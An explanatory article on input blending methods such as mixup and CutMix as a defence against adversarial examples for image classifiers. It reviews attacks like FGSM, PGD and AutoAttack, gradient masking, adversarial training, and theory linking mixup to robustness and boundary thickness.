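# Blending training inputs as a defence against adversarial examples

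## What are adversarial examples, and what is input blending?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and the attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. An image classifier that labelled the original correctly then gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Input blending is a way of training such classifiers. The training program combines two images, say of a dog and a cat, into one, and trains the classifier to divide its answer between "dog" and "cat" in the same proportion as the images were blended. Researchers proposed it partly as a defence against adversarial examples, but whether it works depends a great deal on how hard the attacker tries.

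Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible changes of this kind by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images. The best-known illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an invisible change to the image.

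Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation for this. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves all $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Moving each of them by 8/255 shifts the sum by about $96m$, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

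### Threat models and the two kinds of accuracy

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The attacker may want any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). What the attacker may do is usually a matter of distance. For an image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, the most common rule is

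$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 0.031, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Budgets this small are meant to leave the true label unchanged. They are also a poor portrait of real attackers, who have no reason to respect them. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they think that a classifier which fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

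A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send inputs and read outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the winning class. Defence research mostly assumes the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the designer of a defence should not rely on keeping its workings secret. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the same terms of goals, knowledge and budget to define threat models for much newer systems.

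Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are also given.

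### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error would grow if that value rose a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

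Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is the loss. For logistic regression, a linear model, this step is exactly the most damaging one available. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging one, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

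Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step of size $\alpha_{\text{step}}$, and clips the result whenever a pixel strays too far from the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha_{\text{step}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ does the clipping. The extra steps matter because the gradient changes direction as the image moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported results for a defended CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same throughout.

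Even PGD can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed in particular its usual fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy as the loss to increase. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these increases cross-entropy, and the other increases a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, found a lower robust accuracy than the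 original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

### Oblivious attacks, adaptive attacks and gradient masking

In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know that a defence exists. In the version used in *Mixup Inference* (2019), the attacker builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, and the experimenter then feeds them to the defended system. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that gives no indication of how the defence would fare against someone who knew about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

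In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed how much difference this makes. They tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools, mostly just a better-chosen loss function and plain gradient steps, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits what a fixed suite like AutoAttack can establish.

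Gradient masking is the most common reason for a defence to look better than it is. The defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A change as small as multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the winning class now rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found almost exactly this in one published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

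Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
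- a larger budget does not raise the attacker's success;
- an unlimited budget does not bring that success to 100%.

These signs have been useful in practice. On one model in *RobustBench*, Square Attack did far better than the gradient attacks that preceded it, so the maintainers reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts, and the robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that checking for the five signs is not a sufficient test, because it does not catch every case of masking.

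### Ordinary training and adversarial training

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the $n$ training samples as they stand:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the formula. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

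The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In practice, PGD approximates the exact maximum. The quality of this approximation affects robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD.

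Adversarial training is the standard against which other defences in this area are compared. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in it, and their attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues left its robust accuracy at 47%, consistent with the original claim. However, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy and tends to cause robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. It also requires more computation, because seven PGD steps inside each training step add seven forward and backward passes through the network. Blending is appealing partly because it adds almost no computation.

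### Training on a neighbourhood of the data

Ordinary training constrains the classifier only at the training samples, not at inputs a short distance away. A large network can satisfy this constraint by memorising the samples. One response is to treat each sample as the centre of a neighbourhood and train on points drawn from there. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) builds on vicinal risk minimisation, a formal version of this idea from 2000. Familiar examples of the idea include flipping or slightly rotating a photograph, or adding random noise to it, to create a nearby training input with the same label.

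Adversarial training fits it as well, if we think of it as choosing the worst point in a small neighbourhood instead of a random one. The choice of point matters a great deal. In an early experiment on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack left that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. In thousands of dimensions, random noise almost never points in the direction that causes the errors, so training on a lot of it does almost nothing to protect a network from attacks.

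Mixup, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses a neighbourhood of another shape. It takes two training samples at random and trains on a weighted average of the inputs, with labels averaged by the same weights:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

Before blending, the labels are one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Mixup trains the classifier on points along the straight lines between training images, and the label changes steadily along each line. Flips, rotations and noise all assume that the altered image keeps its original class, whereas mixup teaches the classifier to move gradually from one class to the other.

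The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, a distribution symmetric around one half, so neither sample counts for more on average. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to PGD's step size. With $\alpha = 1$, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller values make weights near 0 or 1 more likely, so that one image dominates, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 mixup becomes ordinary training. Large values concentrate the weights around one half. With $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reduced one standard network's error on unaltered test images from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best. Blending three or more samples gave no further gain, and blending only within a class lost most of the benefit. They also reported fewer errors under attack, though a ten-step white-box attack still fooled the network almost every time.

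A mixup image looks like a double exposure. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, considered such images unnatural and locally ambiguous, and replaced averaging with cutting and pasting:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the rectangle shows image $B$ and the rest shows image $A$. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area, which is also the weight of $B$'s label. For example, a dog image with 40% of its area covered by a cat image gets the label 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat. Yun and colleagues tested one common network on unaltered ImageNet images and measured an error of 21.4% with CutMix, 22.6% with mixup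 and 23.7% with ordinary training.

*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the many later variants into nine families by how they combine samples. These include methods that blend a network's internal features and methods that first locate the important part of each image. Most variants still use a weight to combine two inputs and their labels.

### A blend in numbers

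Take $\lambda = 0.7$ and one pixel, with the value 0.8 in a dog picture and 0.2 in a cat picture. Mixup gives $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, and the label becomes (0.7, 0.3). The loss is cross-entropy, which multiplies each label weight by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability and adds up the results. For three possible predictions it comes to:

| Prediction (dog, cat) | Loss with the pure label (1, 0) | Loss with the blended label (0.7, 0.3) |
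|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1.39 |

More confidence in the right class always lowers the loss when the label is pure, but with a blended label the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the mixture, so overconfidence raises it.

The pixel has moved from 0.8 to 0.62, a distance of 0.18, which is almost six times a budget of 8/255. Under CutMix with the same weight, it would have stayed at 0.8 outside the pasted rectangle or changed to 0.2 inside it, a move of about nineteen times the budget. Blends mostly lie far from the data, while attacks stay close to it. If two images differ by the full range at even one pixel, a blend stays within 8/255 of one of them only when the smaller weight is below about 0.03. That happens in roughly 6% of draws with $\alpha = 1$, but in slightly more than half with $\alpha = 0.2$, so distance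 alone doesn't separate blends from attacks. Even the close blends move towards a randomly chosen training image, whereas an attacker picks the direction that raises the loss.

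## Why might blending make a network harder to fool?

Blending moves training images in random directions, so it isn't obvious why it should help against an attacker who chooses the worst direction. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed mixup, argued informally that a classifier trained on blends should behave almost linearly between training images, so its output should change gradually instead of oscillating. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between random pairs of training images. The mixup network had smaller input gradients there, which means that a small change to the image had less effect on its output. It also less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image.

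These measurements are averages over the kind of point that mixup trains on, but an attacker doesn't choose average points. Mixup also encourages linear behaviour, while Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. Linear behaviour is harmless only if the slope is small in every direction that an attacker can use. Later theory helps explain which slopes mixup reduces, and by how much.

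### Moving an image and keeping its label

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a blend $\tilde{x}$ splits into two parts:

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}),\, \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j) = \lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_j).$$

A blend labelled 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat therefore gives the same average loss as the same blend labelled "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to rewrite mixup without blended labels. Its version moves each training image part of the way towards another random image and keeps the original image's label. The expected loss is exactly the same as for mixup.

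The distribution of the mixing weight has to change, though. If mixup draws $\lambda$ with density $p(\lambda)$, the moved image keeps a share $\lambda$ of itself with density $\lambda\,(p(\lambda) + p(1-\lambda))$. For $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, $p$ is 1 everywhere, and the new density is $2\lambda$. The averages that matter later are

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] = \int_0^1 (1-\lambda)\,2\lambda\,d\lambda = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2] = \int_0^1 (1-\lambda)^2\,2\lambda\,d\lambda = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

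On average, blending moves an image $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$ of the way to another image. This fraction is one third for $\alpha = 1$ and one seventh for $\alpha = 0.2$, and it is always less than one half.

The name "directional adversarial training" overstates what the method does, because it moves images in directions that are not chosen to raise the loss. Archambault and colleagues argued that moving images while keeping their labels stops the model from placing class boundaries very close to the training data. This is plausible, but their experiments measured error only on unaltered images, not under attack.

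### What mixup adds to the loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, started from the same rewriting and asked how the loss changes as an image moves. Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a model that gives an image $x_i$ the score $f(x_i)$ and hence the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-f(x_i)})$ of class 1. Let $r$ be the random other image and $a = 1-\lambda$ the fraction of the way moved. A second-order Taylor expansion in $a$ gives

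$$\ell(x_i + a(r-x_i)) \approx \ell(x_i) + a\,(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f^\top (r-x_i) + \tfrac{a^2}{2}\Big[p_i(1-p_i)\big(\nabla f^\top (r-x_i)\big)^2 + (p_i-y_i)\,(r-x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f\,(r-x_i)\Big],$$

where $\nabla f$ and $\nabla^2 f$ are the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the image, taken at $x_i$. Averaging over $a$, $r$ and the $n$ training images turns the mixup loss into the ordinary loss plus three terms:

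$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x}-x_i),$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^\top\big]\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\big].$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. In words:

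- $R_1$ penalises a model whose score for the right class falls as the image moves towards the average image. The penalty is larger for images that the model still gets partly wrong.
- $R_2$ penalises steep slopes, whether the score rises or falls, in the directions that lead to other training images. Its weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction but only about 0.01 for a 99% confident one.
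- $R_3$ penalises curvature that would raise the loss in those same directions. It vanishes almost everywhere for networks built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, because such networks are linear in pieces.

With $\alpha = 1$ the factors in front of the sums, apart from $1/n$, are $1/3$ for $R_1$ and $1/12$ for $R_2$ and $R_3$.

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps, and a third of the way to another image is not a small step. A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a linear model gives every image of class 1 the score $s$ and every image of class 0 the score $-s$, with equally many of each. The exact mixup loss for $\alpha = 1$ is then easy to compute:

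| Score $s$ | Confidence in the right class | Ordinary loss | Expansion | Exact mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The expansion approximates the loss fairly well for the moderately confident model but misses most of it for the very confident one, because that model's loss is nearly flat at the training images and rises steeply only further away.

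In practice mixup discourages such confidence, which may be why the approximation does better than this in published checks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small ReLU network on a two-dimensional toy dataset, and the approximate and exact losses stayed close throughout. In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) independently derived a different expansion and used it to train LeNet, a small early image network, on CIFAR-10. The training loss, test loss and accuracy closely matched those of real mixup, although they had to leave out the curvature term because it made training unstable. Neither check compared the two losses under attack.

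### The bound on the adversarial loss

The expansion resembles the loss under attack. For a linear model $f(x) = \theta^\top x$, the worst change of Euclidean length $\eta$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, also called the L2 norm) points straight along the weights $\theta$. To second order, it raises the loss on one image to

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(\eta) = \ell + \eta\,|p-y|\,\|\theta\|_2 + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

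Like the mixup expansion, this has one term weighted by the remaining error and another weighted by $p(1-p)$. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that the approximate mixup loss is never smaller than the average of this approximate adversarial loss:

$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d}\,\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{mix}} = c_x\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,\min_i |\cos(\theta, x_i)|.$$

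Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $\cos(\theta, x_i)$ measures how closely the weights line up with the image. The theorem assumes the logistic loss, a model that classifies every training image correctly, and images of length at least $c_x\sqrt{d}$. The proof also assumes that the average training image is zero.

For a correctly classified image, the contribution to $R_1$ is $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,|p_i-y_i|\,|\theta^\top x_i|$. The factor $|\theta^\top x_i|$ equals $\|\theta\|_2$ times the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so this contribution equals the adversarial term if the attacker may push the image by $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ times that distance. For the same push, $R_2$ is at least as large as the remaining adversarial term, because $1/6$ exceeds $(1/3)^2$ and the spread of the other images only increases $R_2$.

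A change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the bound also covers a per-pixel budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$. This makes it possible to compare the radius with the usual 8/255. Assume $\alpha = 1$ and $c_x = 0.25$, which means that pixel values typically differ from their average by a quarter of the full range. Then:

| Smallest $\lvert\cos(\theta, x_i)\rvert$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ |
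|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.4/255 |
| 0.061 | 1.3/255 |
| 0.376 | 8/255 |
| 0.8 | 17/255 |

A cosine of 0.018 is typical of a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Trained weights are not random, so the real cosine should be larger, but it would have to be about twenty times larger for the bound to reach 8/255. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosine in a toy problem with 100 points in ten dimensions, using the gradient of a small ReLU network in place of $\theta$. The smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points ended above 0.8. These results are a poor guide to problems with thousands of dimensions, because random directions are much more closely aligned in ten dimensions, where a cosine of around 0.3 is typical.

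The minimum over all images is pessimistic, because one image near the boundary is enough to make it tiny. The theorem also has a version with a separate radius for each image. Another result gives a lower limit on the radius that does not depend on the number of training images, as long as the possible solutions don't point in too many different directions.

The definition of the radius creates a more basic limitation. For every image, the radius is at most $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ times the distance to the boundary, or a third of that distance for $\alpha = 1$. No push within the radius can therefore change a linear model's decision on a training image. In the made-up case above, the worst covered push lowers a score of 2 to 1.33, and the model still classifies the image correctly. The bound concerns how much the loss rises, not how many images an attacker can flip. The radius also shrinks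 if the boundary lies very close to the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robust accuracy at any fixed budget.

The argument extends to fully connected ReLU networks in which the score equals the gradient times the image, $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$. Most networks have bias terms, so they do not satisfy this condition exactly. The extension also uses only the gradient at the original image, as FGSM does, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claimed an improvement only against small attacks, which they associated with single-step attacks, and left PGD to future work.

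### Directions in which the data barely vary

The slope penalty has a weakness that the bound doesn't show. $R_2$ measures slopes along the differences between training images, so a direction in which the images hardly differ contributes almost nothing, however steep the model is there. For a linear model that is equally confident on all images, with uncorrelated features and an average image of zero, $R_2$ is proportional to the sum, over all features, of each feature's variance times its squared weight.

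As an illustration, and not a measurement, take two features with variances 1 and 0.0001 and weights 1 and 10. An attacker who may change each feature by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon(1 + 10) = 11\varepsilon$. The table shows how much each feature contributes to that shift and to two different penalties:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's shift (absolute weight) | 1 | 10 | 91% |
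| Mixup's $R_2$ (variance × squared weight) | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Gaussian noise (squared weight) | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The second feature accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability, but removing it would reduce mixup's slope penalty by only 1%. $R_1$ has a similar weakness, because it measures slopes only along the line from each image to the average image. The theorem still holds in this example because its radius shrinks as the second weight grows. For a typical point at (1, 0.01), the permitted push is 0.33 if the second weight is zero and 0.036 if it is 10.

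Photographs probably vary little in many directions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so fine checkerboard patterns differ little from one photograph to the next. An attacker with a per-pixel budget can add a checkerboard as easily as any other pattern. Unlike blending, explicit gradient penalties can count the slope equally in every direction, whether or not the data vary in that direction.

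Zhang, Deng and colleagues derived the same weighting for a family of models that includes logistic regression, where the penalty is a multiple of $\theta^\top \hat{\Sigma}_X \theta$ and $\hat{\Sigma}_X$ is the covariance matrix of the data. They used it to argue that mixup reduces overfitting because the penalty adapts to the dimensions the data occupy. This helps standard accuracy, but an attacker can move inputs outside those dimensions. The multiplier in their formula is $\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2]$, which is infinite for every $\alpha$ up to 1, so the formula describes the penalty's shape better than its size.

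The row for Gaussian noise comes from a classical result. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) restates it for linear least squares, where a model fits the labels by minimising squared error. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This penalises the right feature here, but random noise remains a weak defence for images. Over 3,072 values with equal weights, it shifts the score by only about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the product of one weight and the size of the noise. An attacker who changes each value by the same amount can shift the score by 3,072 times that product.

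### A pull towards a linear model

Carratino and colleagues split the same mixup loss in another way, which shows more clearly what kind of slope mixup favours. They treat the image with the larger share of each blend as the main one. Mixup then amounts to ordinary training on data altered in two steps. The first step moves every image towards the average image and every label towards the average label, by a quarter of the way when $\alpha = 1$. The second adds random noise to both. With ten equally common classes, the first step changes the label value for the right class from 1 to 0.775 and the value for each other class from 0 to 0.025. This change to the labels is known as label smoothing, an older technique that makes predictions less confident.

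The noise in the image and the noise in the label are correlated because both come from the same second sample, so the slope term in Carratino and colleagues' expansion pulls the model's gradient towards that of a linear model fitted to the shrunken data, rather than towards zero. Directions are again weighted by how much the data vary along them. As in the expansion of Zhang, Deng and colleagues, the pull fades when predictions become very confident. Label smoothing counteracts this by limiting confidence, and Carratino and colleagues suggested that this interaction may explain why blending only the images works less well than blending both images and labels.

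Pulling a network towards a linear model may not help against attacks, because that linear model may itself be easy to fool. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, least squares sets its weight to its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A feature with a hundredth of another's standard deviation and a tenth of its correlation with the label therefore gets ten times the weight. The two features in the earlier example have these proportions, so an ordinary fit can put a large weight on a nearly constant feature.

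Mixup does nothing to correct it in that case. Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup has no effect at all on linear least squares with an intercept, and Hanselle and colleagues give a compact derivation. Write $R_{\text{ord}}$ for the ordinary squared loss and $c = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$, which is $1/6$ for $\alpha = 1$. The mixup loss is then

$$R_{\text{mixup}}(w) = (1-2c)\,R_{\text{ord}}(w) + 2c\,(\bar{y} - w^\top\bar{x})^2.$$

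The last term is the squared average error, which is zero at the ordinary solution. The rest is the ordinary loss multiplied by two thirds, which has its minimum at the same solution. Mixup therefore produces the same model as ordinary training, with the same adversarial examples.

Gaussian noise does change the solution. In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cut the weight of 10 to about 0.1 and leave the weight of 1 almost untouched. Hanselle and colleagues analysed Wasserstein robustness, which trains a model against the worst small shift of the whole data distribution. This adds a penalty proportional to a norm of the weights. If the shift is limited by its largest change to any feature, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity an attacker exploits.

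Mixup can still matter in least squares if the loss already contains another penalty. For $\alpha = 1$, Gaussian noise applied after mixup acts like noise with 1.5 times the variance, because mixup scales down the rest of the loss but not the noise penalty. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) describes a similar effect in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights), where adding mixup samples shrinks the data term relative to the penalty. When a network is trained with mixup and weight decay, the usual penalty of this kind, part of any change in robustness may come from stronger effective decay.

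Hanselle and colleagues showed by example that the exact cancellation does not carry over to logistic loss, or to squared loss with a model that is nonlinear in its input. So mixup can change a real classifier, but not necessarily for the better. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) found clear failures on data with few features. In one example, three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. Blending the outer points equally gives a training sample at 0 with the outer class's label, which contradicts the real sample there. They calculated that, for a simple classifier, these blends reduce the margin, a measure of how clearly the classifier separates the classes, from its maximum of 1/2 to 7/16.

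Sohn and colleagues also proved that, for some toy datasets, blended labels can leave the decision boundary closer to the data than ordinary training does, even without label conflicts. On five small real datasets that they selected because mixup did worse than ordinary training, mixup lost 7.6 to 12.4 percentage points of standard accuracy. Label conflicts should be rarer in image classification, because two photographs blended together seldom look like a real photograph of a third class.

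## How does blending change the decision boundary?

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which a classifier gives both classes the same probability. An attack succeeds when it pushes an image across a boundary, so a useful defence has to keep the boundary away from the images. Much of the work on blending instead measures how gradually the classifier's confidence changes as an input crosses the boundary.

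### Boundary thickness and margin

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, call this quantity boundary thickness. Take two inputs, $x_r$ and $x_s$, that the classifier assigns to classes $i$ and $j$, and move along the straight line $x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s$ between them. At each point, compute the gap $g_{ij}(x) = P_i(x) - P_j(x)$ between the probabilities of the two classes. Thickness is the length of the stretch where the gap lies between two chosen levels $u$ and $v$, averaged over many pairs:

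$$\Theta(f,u,v) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r,x_s)}\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{u < g_{ij}(x(t)) < v\}\,dt\Big].$$

Yang and colleagues mostly used the levels 0 and 0.75. With two classes, a gap of 0.75 means probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%, so thickness is roughly the distance over which the classifier goes from fairly sure to undecided. They used a random training image as $x_r$ and an adversarial example made from it as $x_s$, using 20 steps of PGD under a limit on Euclidean distance. Measuring between random pairs of training images takes less computation, but it gave much larger values, probably because the lines between such pairs cross the boundary at a slant.

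The margin, an older measure, is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image. It depends on where the boundary lies, whereas thickness depends on how sharp the transition is. Formally, the margin is a special case of thickness in which the levels are 0 and 1, $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, and the minimum over images replaces the average.

A linear classifier with two classes makes the difference clear. If its score is $z = w^\top x + b$, the gap is $2/(1+e^{-z}) - 1$, which equals 0 at $z = 0$ and 0.75 at $z = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Along the direction of $w$, the score changes by $\|w\|$ per unit of distance, so

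$$\Theta(f, 0, 0.75) = \frac{\ln 7}{\|w\|}.$$

The thickness is about 0.97 for $\|w\| = 2$ and 0.49 for $\|w\| = 4$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ therefore halves the thickness but doesn't change any decisions. Every image keeps the same distance from the boundary and the same adversarial examples. The same happens if we multiply a network's final scores by a constant, so thickness alone can't determine robust accuracy.

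The two could still go together in practice. If a line starts at a confidently classified image and crosses the boundary once, the thickness along it can't exceed the distance to the boundary, so a thick boundary rules out a very close crossing in that direction. For linear classifiers that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, Yang and colleagues also proved that the shorter the weight vector, the less it can lean away from the direction with the largest margin. The earlier two-feature model was easy to attack because its weight vector leaned towards a nearly constant feature.

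### The minimax claim

Mixup trains a classifier to change its output at a constant rate along the line between two images. Yang and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a classifier that does this perfectly maximises the worst-case boundary thickness. This is the smallest thickness over all pairs of output levels that are $1/c$ apart, for a fixed whole number $c > 1$.

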